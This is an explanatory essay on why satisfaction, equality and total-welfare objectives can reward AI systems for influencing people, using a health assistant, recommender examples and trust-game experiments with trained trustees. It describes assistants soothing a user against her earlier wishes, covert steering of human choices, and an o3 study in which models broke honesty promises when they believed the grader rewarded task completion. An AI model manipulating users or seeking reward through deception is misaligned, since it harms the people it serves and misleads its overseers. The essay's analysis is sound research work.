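# Why benevolent and fairness objectives can still reward influencing the people they serve

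## How a goal can reward influence without any wish to manipulate

The makers of a health assistant, a program that plans meals, answers questions about diet and orders food, want its users to be well. They cannot measure wellbeing directly, so they score the program on how satisfied each user is. The score rises if a user's health improves, but it also rises if she stops caring about her health. More generally, even when designers choose a goal out of benevolence or fairness, a system can score better on it by changing what people do, believe or want than by leaving them alone.

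*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant soothes her worries, because it was trained for her future satisfaction and soothing her produces more of it than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up sincerely content, although her earlier self might be horrified. The designers wanted a satisfied user, and nobody in the story set out to manipulate her, if manipulation means influencing a person covertly or by getting round their judgement.

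### Objectives, policies and horizons

The usual way to train a system towards a score is reinforcement learning. A program tries actions and receives a number after each, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that it collects more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). It earns a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature. At first the policy is practically random and the temperature swings wildly. After many trials, training produces a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

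The objective is the quantity that training is meant to maximize. Its standard form is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, a sum of rewards over T steps. T is the horizon, the number of steps counted when comparing policies. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The best strategy for the health assistant depends on the horizon. As an invented example, suppose that Alice reports her satisfaction every week on a scale from 0 to 10, and that she would report 5 if the assistant did nothing. If it coaches her, she reports 3 for the first four weeks and 8 every week after that. If it soothes her, she reports 7 from the start. Without discounting, soothing gives a higher total than coaching over any horizon shorter than 20 weeks, and coaching gives a higher total over any longer one. Doing nothing is never best, because soothing always gives a higher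 total.

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback mostly use the shortest possible horizon, T = 1. As Lambert explains, an episode usually consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. The reward comes from a separate model trained on people's judgements of which answers they prefer. Companies can also train over several turns of conversation, with a longer horizon.

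### The argument in premises

With these terms the reasoning behind Alice's case fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. The score depends on what people do, believe or want.
2. The system's actions affect what people do, believe or want.
3. Training, or some other process, searches for the policy with the highest score.

Conclusion: changing people can be part of the best policy.

This argument doesn't require a wish to manipulate, or an objective that is greedy or careless. But each premise depends on facts about the world and may not hold.

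Objectives often depend on what people do, such as clicking, rating or buying. A welfare objective does too because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) explains, a system cannot observe a person's true wellbeing and has to estimate it from her behaviour, feedback and language. Even an objective that rewards only accuracy can depend on people's behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users, either by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

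The score doesn't depend on people when the system's actions can't affect it through them, as with a thermostat that responds only to a thermometer. Designers can also remove this dependence on purpose, for instance by rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original tastes. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that removing the incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable serves as its proxy, since controlling the proxy may lead to the same decisions.

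The system also needs some power to influence people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system with little effect on its users will probably have no incentive to change them, because doing so is impossible or not worth the effort. Where influence is easy, the incentive will often be there. Measurements of how easily present systems influence people are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.8 percentage points of persuasiveness. It also reports that tailoring messages to the individual produced gains of around 3 points in some studies and small or null effects in others. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work in which conversational agents measurably shifted users' beliefs, at least for a short time, during everyday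 requests for advice. Those agents were pursuing hidden incentives, so the result bears on whether a chatbot can influence people, not on whether a benevolent objective would lead it to. Even modest influence is enough to create the incentive if the other ways of raising the score are harder.

The learning process must also be able to find the influence. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. To show that these can differ, they built a toy task with two quantities to guess, each averaging zero, so that zero was the best guess for both. However, a guess above 0.5 for one quantity made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. An ordinary learner, which corrected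 itself by its immediate error, did not exploit this effect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and kept replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners now exploited the effect, in some settings at high rates, although the measure of success had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests.

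Training over a short horizon can hide an incentive to influence people, but not reliably. Carroll, Foote and colleagues observe that a system trained over a few steps cannot discover influence that takes longer to exert, or benefit from influence whose rewards come later. But even a one-step horizon can reward influence that has an immediate benefit. Their example is clickbait, which gets the click today but erodes the user's trust later, so only a long horizon includes the loss in the score. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In Alice's invented figures, the longer horizon also favours the coach.

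Even if all three premises hold, they show only that changing people *can* be part of the best policy. Whether it is depends on the alternatives. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a recommender that earns 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches that preference, as well as any addictive content. If the recommender can observe the preference, matching it and serving addictive content both always earn 1, so the two policies tie. If it can't, guessing the preference earns only one half on average, while addictive content still earns 1. Serving addictive content is then the only best policy, although the objective hasn't changed.

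### Influence measured against doing nothing

Saying that a system influenced someone means comparing what happened with a baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Their definitions, set in a formal model of people whose preferences change, concern influence on a person's "cognitive state", which consists of her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates an outcome. The definitions extend easily to behaviour. Let X be the whole course of what a person does, believes and wants over the horizon, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing.

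- The inaction baseline is the probability distribution of X when the system does nothing, P(X | π₀).
- A policy π influences the person if it leads to a different distribution, so that P(X | π) ≠ P(X | π₀).
- An objective creates an incentive to influence if P(X | π\*) ≠ P(X | π₀) for every policy π\* that scores best.

If every available policy leaves the person on the baseline, she cannot be influenced in this sense and no objective can create the incentive. The last definition also requires every best policy to influence the person, so if doing nothing ties for first place, there is no incentive, however many other best policies interfere with people. In Alice's case doing nothing never scores best, so the objective creates an incentive to influence her at any horizon. The definition treats coaching and soothing the same way.

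The notion of an incentive to influence is very broad. Suppose a tutoring program is scored on the number of problems a pupil can solve at the end of term. If she would not learn fractions without it, the program must change her beliefs about fractions to get the best score, so every optimal policy influences her. Any useful teacher meets the definition in the same way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues remark that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Krueger and colleagues mention a device that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and its predictions of a crash turn out false, as intended. An incentive to influence people is therefore not necessarily a fault.

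The definition also covers side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a program only for acting at random. If random actions happen to shift people's views in a regular way, the objective creates an incentive to influence, even though the score does not depend on those views. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept this consequence deliberately, because successful optimisation changes people's views whether or not the objective rewards the change, and they doubt that unplanned effects on people are reliably harmless.

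Defining "doing nothing" is more awkward, because a recommender that recommends nothing is a blank page, which is not a realistic alternative. In their clickbait example, Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site ranking posts by votes would serve it, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to the alternative of comparing a person with her earlier self, because people change without any help from machines, and many of those changes are good, such as learning what is in the news. The inaction baseline at least does not attribute those changes to the system.

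### Influence as a means

Other researchers reserve the word "incentive" for influence that helps to earn the score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this an *instrumental control incentive* and defines it with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's decision D and its score U. The test for a variable X keeps a best policy fixed but gives X the value it would have had under some other decision d. If this changes the expected score for every best policy, given what the system can observe when it decides (E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]), then controlling X helps to earn the score.

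Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from D through X to U. In their example, a system chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks that make up the score. The resulting opinions are on the chain, but the opinions the user held beforehand are not, because no choice of posts can alter them. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up emotion raise the click rate.

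A chain of this kind shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the actual quantities. The diagrams also don't measure how strong the incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and drawing them requires knowing the causal relations. That is hard with people, because the line between their beliefs and their preferences is often unclear.

The thermostat shows how the broad and narrow definitions differ. In winter, the occupants wear jumpers when the heater is off and take them off once the room is warm. Every best policy warms the room and so changes what the occupants do, which is an incentive to influence under the broad definition. It is not one under the narrow definition, because the jumpers don't affect the thermometer reading. If the score is instead the number of complaints, the heater affects the occupants' comfort, which affects how much they complain,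 so their comfort becomes a means to a better score. A device that can only work a switch has few ways to influence their comfort, and being able to talk would give it many more.

The two notions agree about a teacher and a flatterer. The teacher's lessons change what the pupil knows, and that knowledge produces the exam mark on which the school judges the teacher. The flatterer's compliments change the listener's mood, and the mood produces the approving rating. Both change the person as a means to the score, so the narrow notion exempts the thermostat but does not distinguish the teacher from the flatterer. Those two differ in whether the score was supposed to reflect the change, and in whether the change comes about through the person's own judgement. Arrows between causes and effects record neither difference, so a test of acceptable influence needs other information.

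Removing the chain also doesn't guarantee that people stay as they were. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, stress that a system with no incentive to control something may still disturb it as a side effect. That is safe only if the thing is what they call stable, meaning that undirected influence seldom harms it. They hypothesize that political beliefs are relatively stable.

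### Reward, behaviour, intention and wrong

We can often work out what an objective rewards before building the system, but we have to observe what training produces. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several reasons why a system may never act on an incentive: too little data, training or capacity, or a search that gets stuck on a policy that is good but not the best.

A system may also do what the objective rewards without representing the reward at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model were seeking reward. The versions came from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies further on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output. Some copies were trained on documents saying that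 the grader rewards completed tasks, and others on documents saying that it rewards honesty. The model was then given a task it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9% of the time after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behaviour had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The experiment concerned coding tasks and promises, not winning over users, but it shows that researchers can test whether a trained system is seeking reward instead of assuming it from the objective.

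Ward and colleagues define intention separately, without making any claim about inner experience. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a neighbour's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if the money had been coming anyway. Destroying the car was not intended, since he would have lit the fire even if the car was going to be destroyed regardless. By the same test, the health assistant soothes Alice in order to calm her if it would do just as well by keeping quiet when her worries were certain to fade by themselves. Ward and colleagues prove that intention in this sense follows the same rule about chains of arrows as the instrumental control incentive.

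It is less obvious who or what has the intention. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would work as before, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known. So the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. The same is true of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, because they no longer change once training ends. The aim of calming Alice may therefore belong to the training process more than to the program on her phone. That does not excuse the people who run the process, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues say expressly that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build.

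A system's incentive and intent do not determine whether its influence is wrong. Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat covertness and harm as separate from these. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her, and it matters because she cannot consent to or resist influence she is unaware of. Suppose the assistant told Alice openly that it would like her to worry less about her diet, and explained why. Its objective and intention would be unchanged, and her health might suffer just as much, but she could argue with it.

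## Why equalising earnings rewards winning people's trust

The health assistant's case is hard to check because nobody can directly measure how well Alice is. In a trust game, all the outcomes that count are amounts of money, so researchers can work out exactly what a fair-sounding objective rewards and then observe what a program trained on it does with real people. One player, the investor, decides how much of a sum to give to another, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Both can gain, but only if the investor first risks getting nothing back.

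In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained two programs to play the trustee, one for its own gain and the other to leave both players with equal earnings. Both learned to make large early repayments to people who had trusted them with very little.

### Ten rounds against a trained trustee

The game lasts ten rounds. In each round, the investor receives a fresh 20 units and gives the trustee as many as she likes. The experimenter triples what she gives, and the trained trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. If she gives 10 and the trustee returns half of the resulting 30, she ends the round with 25 and the trustee with 15. Each player's earnings are the sum over all ten rounds.

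Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained their trustees against a simulated investor. To build it, they recorded 232 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, playing against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. (Dezfouli and colleagues write "random investor" here, apparently by mistake, since the people were the investors. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes the same condition as play against a random trustee.) The people generally invested more when the trustee had just returned a larger share.

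The researchers then fitted a recurrent neural network to the records. The network kept a running summary of the game so far and used it to predict which of five ranges the next investment would fall into, from 0–4 units up to 17–20. It had only three cells, according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

Once the simulated investor was fixed, the researchers trained the trustees by deep Q-learning, in which a second network estimates how much reward each possible repayment will bring over the rest of the game. This network's inputs were the round number, the latest investment, and the simulated investor's internal state and predictions. When a trustee later played a real person, the simulated investor ran alongside and used her moves to update its summary of her, so the trustee always had a forecast of what she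 would do next.

The two trustees differed only in their objective. MAX was rewarded each round with what it kept, which was three times the investment minus the repayment. FAIR received zero for the first nine rounds and, after the tenth, minus the absolute difference between the two players' total earnings, so its best possible score was 0. If one player finished with 260 units and the other with 230, FAIR scored −30, whichever player was ahead.

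MAX played 209 people and FAIR played 155. MAX earned about 273 units per game according to Zhang and colleagues, significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee. FAIR had a significantly smaller gap in earnings than MAX or the random trustee. MAX and FAIR both did slightly worse against people than against the simulated investor, which Dezfouli and colleagues think may partly reflect differences between the groups of people they recruited.

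MAX began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested only about 4 units in an early round, it returned as much as 75%. FAIR also answered small early investments with large repayments. Later, its repayments varied with the size of the investment. For an investment of 10 units, it returned around 30%, which leaves each player with about 20. FAIR repaid more than MAX overall, and people invested more as the game went on. Zhang and colleagues add that FAIR's repayment rate fell from the third round onwards, while people kept investing heavily.

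### What the FAIR objective penalises

None of the arithmetic that follows comes from the paper; it is the author's own, worked from the rules of the game. Let x be the investment in a round and r the share of the tripled sum that the trustee returns. The investor ends the round with 20 − x + 3rx and the trustee with 3x(1 − r). These are equal when

r = 2/3 − 10/(3x).

To equalise earnings, the trustee should return half of the tripled sum to an investor who hands over all 20 units and a third to one who hands over 10, close to what FAIR returned. At 5 units the share is zero, since both players then have 15. Below 5 the formula gives a negative share, because the investor is already ahead and any repayment would widen the gap. An investor who hands over 4 units, for example, has 16 left to the trustee's 12.

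The same holds for the game as a whole. If the investor hands over X units in total and gets R back, she finishes ahead of the trustee by 200 − 4X + 2R, which can be zero only if X is at least 50. If she hands over 2 units in every round, she will finish at least 120 units ahead, however much the trustee returns. Getting her to hand over more is the only way to improve the score. So the objective penalises a refusal to trust, although its formula includes only earnings.

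Large early repayments make no sense for a trustee trying to equalise earnings if each round counts by itself. If someone hands over 4 units and the trustee returns 75% of the tripled sum, she ends the round with 25 and the trustee with 3. That is a gap of 22, compared with 4 if the trustee had returned nothing. A trustee considering only one round would therefore return nothing, but over several rounds a large early repayment can make total earnings more equal. Suppose, as an invented example, that the game has three rounds and that this repayment persuades her to hand over 12 units in the second. The trustee returns a quarter of the tripled sum, so she ends that round with 17 and the trustee with 27. In the third round she hands over 8 and gets nothing back, which leaves her with 12 and the trustee with 24. Each player has then earned 54 in total, exactly the equality the trustee was aiming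 for.

If the investor hands over all 20 of her units, the trustee can earn 60 by keeping everything. An equal split gives each player 10 + x, where x is the amount invested, so an investor who hands over fewer than 10 units ends up with less than the 20 she started with. In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) derive the best choice for an investor who cares only about her own expected earnings. They assume that the share returned does not fall as the investment grows. She should hand over everything if the share she expects back, multiplied by the growth factor, is above 1, and nothing if it is below 1. When the experimenter triples the money, she therefore needs to expect more than a third back. An equal split returns more than a third only when x is above 10, so a trustee that equalised every round would reward trust only from people who handed over more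 than half of their money.

To equalise earnings over the whole game, a trustee must return 2/3 − 100/(3X) of all the tripled money, which is never more than half because X cannot exceed 200. If it returns 75% at the start, it must return less than half later. FAIR's repayments fall after the third round, which is consistent with this.

Once investments average more than 5 units a round, FAIR's score no longer depends on how much the investor trusts the trustee. An investor who hands over 5 units every round and gets nothing back finishes with 150, and so does the trustee. If she hands over everything and gets half back each time, both finish with 300, which is more than MAX typically took from people. Both games score 0. Yet Dezfouli and colleagues report that FAIR's repayments guided people towards high investments, probably because large investments give the trustee more control over the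 final gap. The difference between returning nothing and returning everything changes the gap by six times the investment, which is 24 units if the investor hands over 4 and 120 if she hands over 20. People are unpredictable and the trustee has only five levels of repayment, so it needs to be able to make large corrections. High trust therefore helps it equalise earnings, even though the objective does not reward trust directly.

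### How much influence the experiment shows

Whether this is an incentive to influence investors depends on what they would do otherwise. For a trustee, doing nothing most naturally means returning nothing. That policy gets a perfect score only if the investor hands over exactly 50 units in total. If she would soon stop investing when nothing came back, every policy that scores well has to change what she does. But if she would hand over 8 units in every round regardless of what came back, the trustee could equalise every round by returning a quarter each time, without changing her investments.

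Many people probably need little persuading to invest. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* reports that healthy investors playing the same game with human trustees handed over about half of their money on average. That is twice what equality requires, although the human trustees may have been encouraging them too. The incentive to win trust therefore matters mainly with cautious investors and those whom a few bad rounds would make cautious.

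The smaller gap does not by itself prove that FAIR changed how much anyone invested. A trustee could have narrowed the gap by dividing the same investments more evenly. The comparison with random repayments cannot separate the two explanations, because a trustee that returns half on average, whatever the investor puts in, leaves the investor ahead by 200 − X, as calculated above, and almost any deliberate attempt at equality should do better. The rise in investments during the game and FAIR's behaviour in the early rounds are better evidence. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that a trustee balancing each round separately would follow the same strategy in all ten, and FAIR did not. Comparing FAIR with such a trustee would have been more informative, because any extra investment under FAIR could then have been attributed to its planning.

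MAX and FAIR are hard to tell apart by their opening moves, because early on both have a reason to be generous to someone who invests little. In the last round there is no later investment to win, so MAX keeps everything, while FAIR still returns whatever brings the totals closest together.

### Other ideas of fairness in the same game

Equal earnings is only one idea of fairness. A designer might want to maximise the worse-off player's earnings, or the two players' combined earnings. She might also require the trustee to treat every investor alike by following a fixed rule, such as always returning half. The table, again the author's own calculation, gives the best score a trustee can reach in a single round under each objective, assuming it can return any share. A trustee scores 1 for following the fixed rule and 0 for breaking it.

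| Objective | Investor hands over 4 | Investor hands over 10 | Investor hands over 20 | Does a larger investment improve the best score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap in earnings | −4 | 0 | 0 | Up to 5 units, then no |
| Best result for the worse-off player | 12 | 20 | 30 | Yes, all the way to 20 |
| Largest total | 28 | 40 | 60 | Yes, all the way to 20 |
| Fixed rule: always return half | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

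Concern for the worse-off player rewards trust over a much wider range of investments than equality does. While x is below 5, the trustee is the poorer player even if it returns nothing, and each extra unit invested gives it 3 more. Above 5, the best it can do is split the money equally, so each extra unit adds 1 to each player's earnings. Total earnings are 20 + 2x, which rise by 2 for every unit invested and do not depend on r. If the objective is to maximise this total, repayments matter only because they affect later investments, and a trustee that could keep people investing without repaying them would score as well as a generous one.

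Under the fixed rule, the trustee gains nothing from a larger investment, though the rule can still encourage one as a side effect. An investor who gets half back ends the round with 20 + x/2, so anyone who works this out will hand over everything. The rule also equalises earnings only if the investor hands over all 20 units. If she hands over 10, she ends with 25 and the trustee with 15. The incentive to attract larger investments can also return when the rule is designed, if the designers choose the share to return by testing which share brings in the largest investments.

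### Levelling down

FAIR rates 150 each and 300 each equally, which is a small example of an old problem with equality. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Parfit examines the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. On that view, removing an inequality is in one way an improvement, however it happens, so blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better, even if it didn't help people who are already blind. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection.

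Few people care only about equality. Parfit calls those who do pure egalitarians, and observes that they must prefer a world with everyone at 150 to one with half the people at 199 and half at 200. FAIR's score ranks outcomes the same way. Suppose an investor hands over everything for nine rounds and gets half back each time, then hands over 12 units in the last round and gets a quarter back. She finishes with 287 and the trustee with 297, for a score of −10. The game in which she hands over 5 units every round for no return leaves each player with 150 and scores 0. FAIR ranks that game higher, although both players are far poorer and she has lost 50 units by taking part.

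Philosophers disagree about how damaging the objection is. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, thinks it has considerable force but is not decisive, since it is not absurd to say that universal misfortune would be better in one respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin maintains that it can be resisted. Most egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can say that levelling down makes things worse overall. A designer can't rely on this reply, because FAIR contains no second value that could outweigh equality.

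We could repair the objective by adding total earnings to the score, as a pluralist would, or by maximising the earnings of the worse-off player. Parfit prefers what he calls the Priority View, on which we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are. He compares badly off people to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, whether or not anyone is below them. On this view, a benefit to a badly off person counts for more because of her own situation, and closing the gap between people has no value in itself.

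All three repairs avoid preferring 150 each to 287 and 297. They also extend the reward for winning trust to the whole range of investments, because the experimenter triples only the money that the investor hands over. FAIR gave the trustee no direct reason to raise investments above an average of 5 units, but any of these repairs gives it a reason to raise them to 20. Making a fairness objective more humane can therefore strengthen its incentive to influence people. This isn't an argument against the repairs, since an investor who hands over 20 units and gets back half of the tripled amount is 10 units better off.

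The objection does not apply to the fixed rule, for a different reason. Parfit distinguishes the belief that inequality is bad from the belief that it is unjust, which is a complaint about how someone produced it. People who hold the second belief may think that a distributor must treat everyone alike, yet see no need to correct inequality that arises in some other way. A trustee that always returns half meets that standard, but FAIR does not because it returned different shares to different people depending on how they had played and how it expected them to respond.

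### A person who dislikes inequality

Economists have a model of fair-minded people that also covers the trust game. In Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, a person who earns m while the other player earns n has the utility

U = m − α·max(n − m, 0) − β·max(m − n, 0).

The second term is the loss from being behind, and the third is the loss from being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α, and that β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a β of one half is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer player. They exclude a β of 1 because someone with that value would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which they find very implausible. They use equal earnings as the standard of fairness because people in a laboratory arrive as equals,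 know nothing about each other and get their roles by chance.

FAIR is more extreme than anyone in this model because it leaves out m, so it would give up any amount of its own earnings to remove a gap of one unit. The model's people also care about their own earnings, so they always want more trust, however much they dislike inequality. By the author's calculation for a single round, a trustee with β above one half splits the money equally once it has received at least 5 units, and its utility is 10 + x. A trustee with β below one half keeps everything, and its utility is (3 − 4β)x + 20β. Utility rises with x in both cases, and also below 5 units.

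Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, used a version of this utility to simulate both players over ten rounds. They kept only the aversion to being ahead, which they call guilt, and set its strength to 0, 0.4 or 1. The simulated players also differed in how many rounds they planned ahead and whether they modelled the other player's reasoning. Trustees with the strongest guilt began by returning more than the fair split if they understood their effect on the investor, and this led to larger investments. Equally guilty trustees without that understanding returned much less, too little to increase cooperation. A trustee that wants a fair result can therefore still benefit from influencing the investor.

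Trustees with a guilt of 0.4 began in the same way if they planned seven rounds ahead, but later exploited the investor. The simpler simulated investors took them for the guiltiest type until near the end. Trustees with the same guilt who planned only two rounds ahead started exploiting too early and built up much less trust.

### Is this more than ordinary reciprocity?

A sceptic might say that FAIR did what any decent person would do. People return kindnesses, others trust them more as a result, and nobody calls this steering.

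Strict reciprocity doesn't fit the early rounds, though. In the economist Matthew Rabin's model, as Fehr and Schmidt summarise it, people want to be kind to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them. A trustee like that would return little to someone who had handed over 4 units out of 20, but FAIR and MAX both made large repayments to such people early on.

But human trustees often do the same, and researchers call it coaxing. *A Model of Trust Processes in Borderline Personality Disorder* defines it as a large repayment that signals trustworthiness in order to bring larger investments later. National Geographic's *Why cooperation is hard for people with borderline personality disorder* describes an experiment in which healthy trustees answered offers of $5 or less with generous returns 45% of the time, compared with 25% for trustees with the disorder. Coaxing was the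 most successful response to a low offer. There is good reason to want someone to coax because, as *(Re)building Cooperation* (2026) notes, a single failure to reciprocate can lead to a breakdown that is hard to repair even when both players would gain. Not all human generosity is strategic, though. Hula and colleagues mention that many trustees return an even split in the tenth round, when they have nothing more to gain.

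The sceptic is therefore right that coaxing is ordinary, and often welcome. But a generous repayment from a person is some evidence that they will go on being generous, whereas a 75% repayment from an equalising trustee is evidence that it will repay less later, since it can return at most half over the whole game. An investor who expects the generosity to continue will be mistaken, even though every repayment was real.

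Another experiment in the same paper involved much more plainly covert influence. In it, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a program decided in advance which choices would earn a reward. The program had to assign 25 rewards to each square but scored only when people picked the one it was promoting. It assigned rewards to the other square mostly when people were unlikely to choose it, so people seldom saw those rewards. They picked the promoted square 70% of the time. In the trust game, the investor sees every repayment, but not the forecast of her next move on which the trustee based it.

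### Language models as investors

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as the investor, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. They told each model to maximise its earnings and recorded 200 games against a random trustee. They used these records to train new MAX and FAIR trustees for each model, then ran 50 games with each.

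GPT-3.5 kept investing even when it got little back, and its MAX trustee earned 377 units. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that their MAX trustees finished behind them, even though the trustees occasionally made large repayments to keep them investing. Gemini-1.5 also finished slightly ahead of its MAX trustee, with 224 units to 205. With FAIR trustees, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 gradually cut their investments even when they received moderate repayments, so both sides earned little, whereas human investors and their FAIR trustee both did well.

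The games between GPT-3.5 and its FAIR trustee are the most useful for the argument about trust. This trustee returned little or nothing in the early rounds and more later. It did not need to be generous early on, because GPT-3.5 was already investing. The same objective produced early generosity towards cautious people, and both results are what the arithmetic would lead one to expect.

Trust depends on how a partner is described as well as on the partner's record. In *Social Priors* (2026), language models trained to be antisocial played a similar game. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the models sent $7.30 out of $10 to a generic person, but only $3.70 to a partner described as a user of an AI assistant. A trustee facing such an investor would have to do more to earn the same investment.

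### Small stakes and unasked questions

Dezfouli and colleagues paid each participant 40 cents plus one cent per unit earned. Keeping everything for ten rounds was worth $2, and full trust with an equal split was worth $3. People may well be more careful with their savings than with sums this small. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency that led the research, Dezfouli called its implications "potentially quite staggering" but also described the work as theoretical. A game with about a dollar at stake is limited evidence for such large implications. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) observes that little research examines how players win trust, since most studies concern the decision to trust.

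Investors could hand over nothing, but they couldn't leave the game, so the experiment can't show whether an equalising objective would also reward keeping people in it. The fixed number of rounds also matters, because most services people use have no known end. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites experiments in which experienced players trusted each other much less when the game had a definite end than when it could go on indefinitely.

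It is also unclear why the trustee's earnings should count, since Parfit's egalitarians care about people and this trustee was a program with no use for money. If only the investor's earnings had mattered, the best policy would have been to return everything. An investor who handed over 20 units would then have received 60, twice what an equal split allows. The experiment applies more easily to a machine that divides money between two people who both have a claim to it.

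Dezfouli and colleagues also did not report asking the players whether they would have approved of how the trustee influenced them. Fehr and Schmidt's model suggests that the players' answers might have differed. In the three-round example, the investor ended with 54 units in an equal result, when she could have kept 60 and left the trustee with nothing. She prefers the equal result if her β is above 0.1, because a lead of 60 would then reduce her utility by more than the 6 extra units would add. With a β below 0.1, she would have preferred not to be influenced.

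## Why raising total welfare rewards keeping people involved

A designer can avoid levelling down by maximising the sum of what people gain, since 300 units each then always beats 150 each. Researchers who train programs to distribute money or other resources often choose this objective. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) lists total returns, equality and players' votes as things such programs maximise, and *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) defines social welfare as the sum of everyone's returns.

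Total welfare is a sum, and a person adds to it only while they take part. The objective can therefore reward a program for keeping people involved, whether or not staying makes them better off.

### Four people and a shared pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a program, which they call a social planner, to manage a common pool of 200 units for four people. In each round the program offers each player some of the pool, and the player decides how much to return and keeps the rest. This reverses the roles in the two-player trust game with MAX and FAIR, since here the program hands over the money and people choose what to send back. Whatever they return grows by 40% and goes into the pool, which can never hold more than 200 units and cannot recover once it is empty. The game lasted 40 rounds, but the players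 did not know this. The researchers paid them only for the rounds up to a randomly chosen one, so that nobody could plan for the end.

The planner's score is the total that the four players keep over all the rounds. As Koster and colleagues point out, longer games therefore score higher.

If everyone keeps everything in the first round, the group earns 200 units and the game is over. If the players together return five sevenths of a full pool, about 143 units, growth refills it and they can keep about 57 units in every round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. A planner that counted only one round would score best if players returned nothing. Over two rounds, it would score higher if they returned five sevenths in the first and nothing in the second, because they would keep about 257 units instead of 200. So a planner scored on total earnings over more than one round gains by getting people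 to give money back. But each player earns more in the short run by keeping her offer and leaving the others to refill the pool.

### The planner against three simple rules

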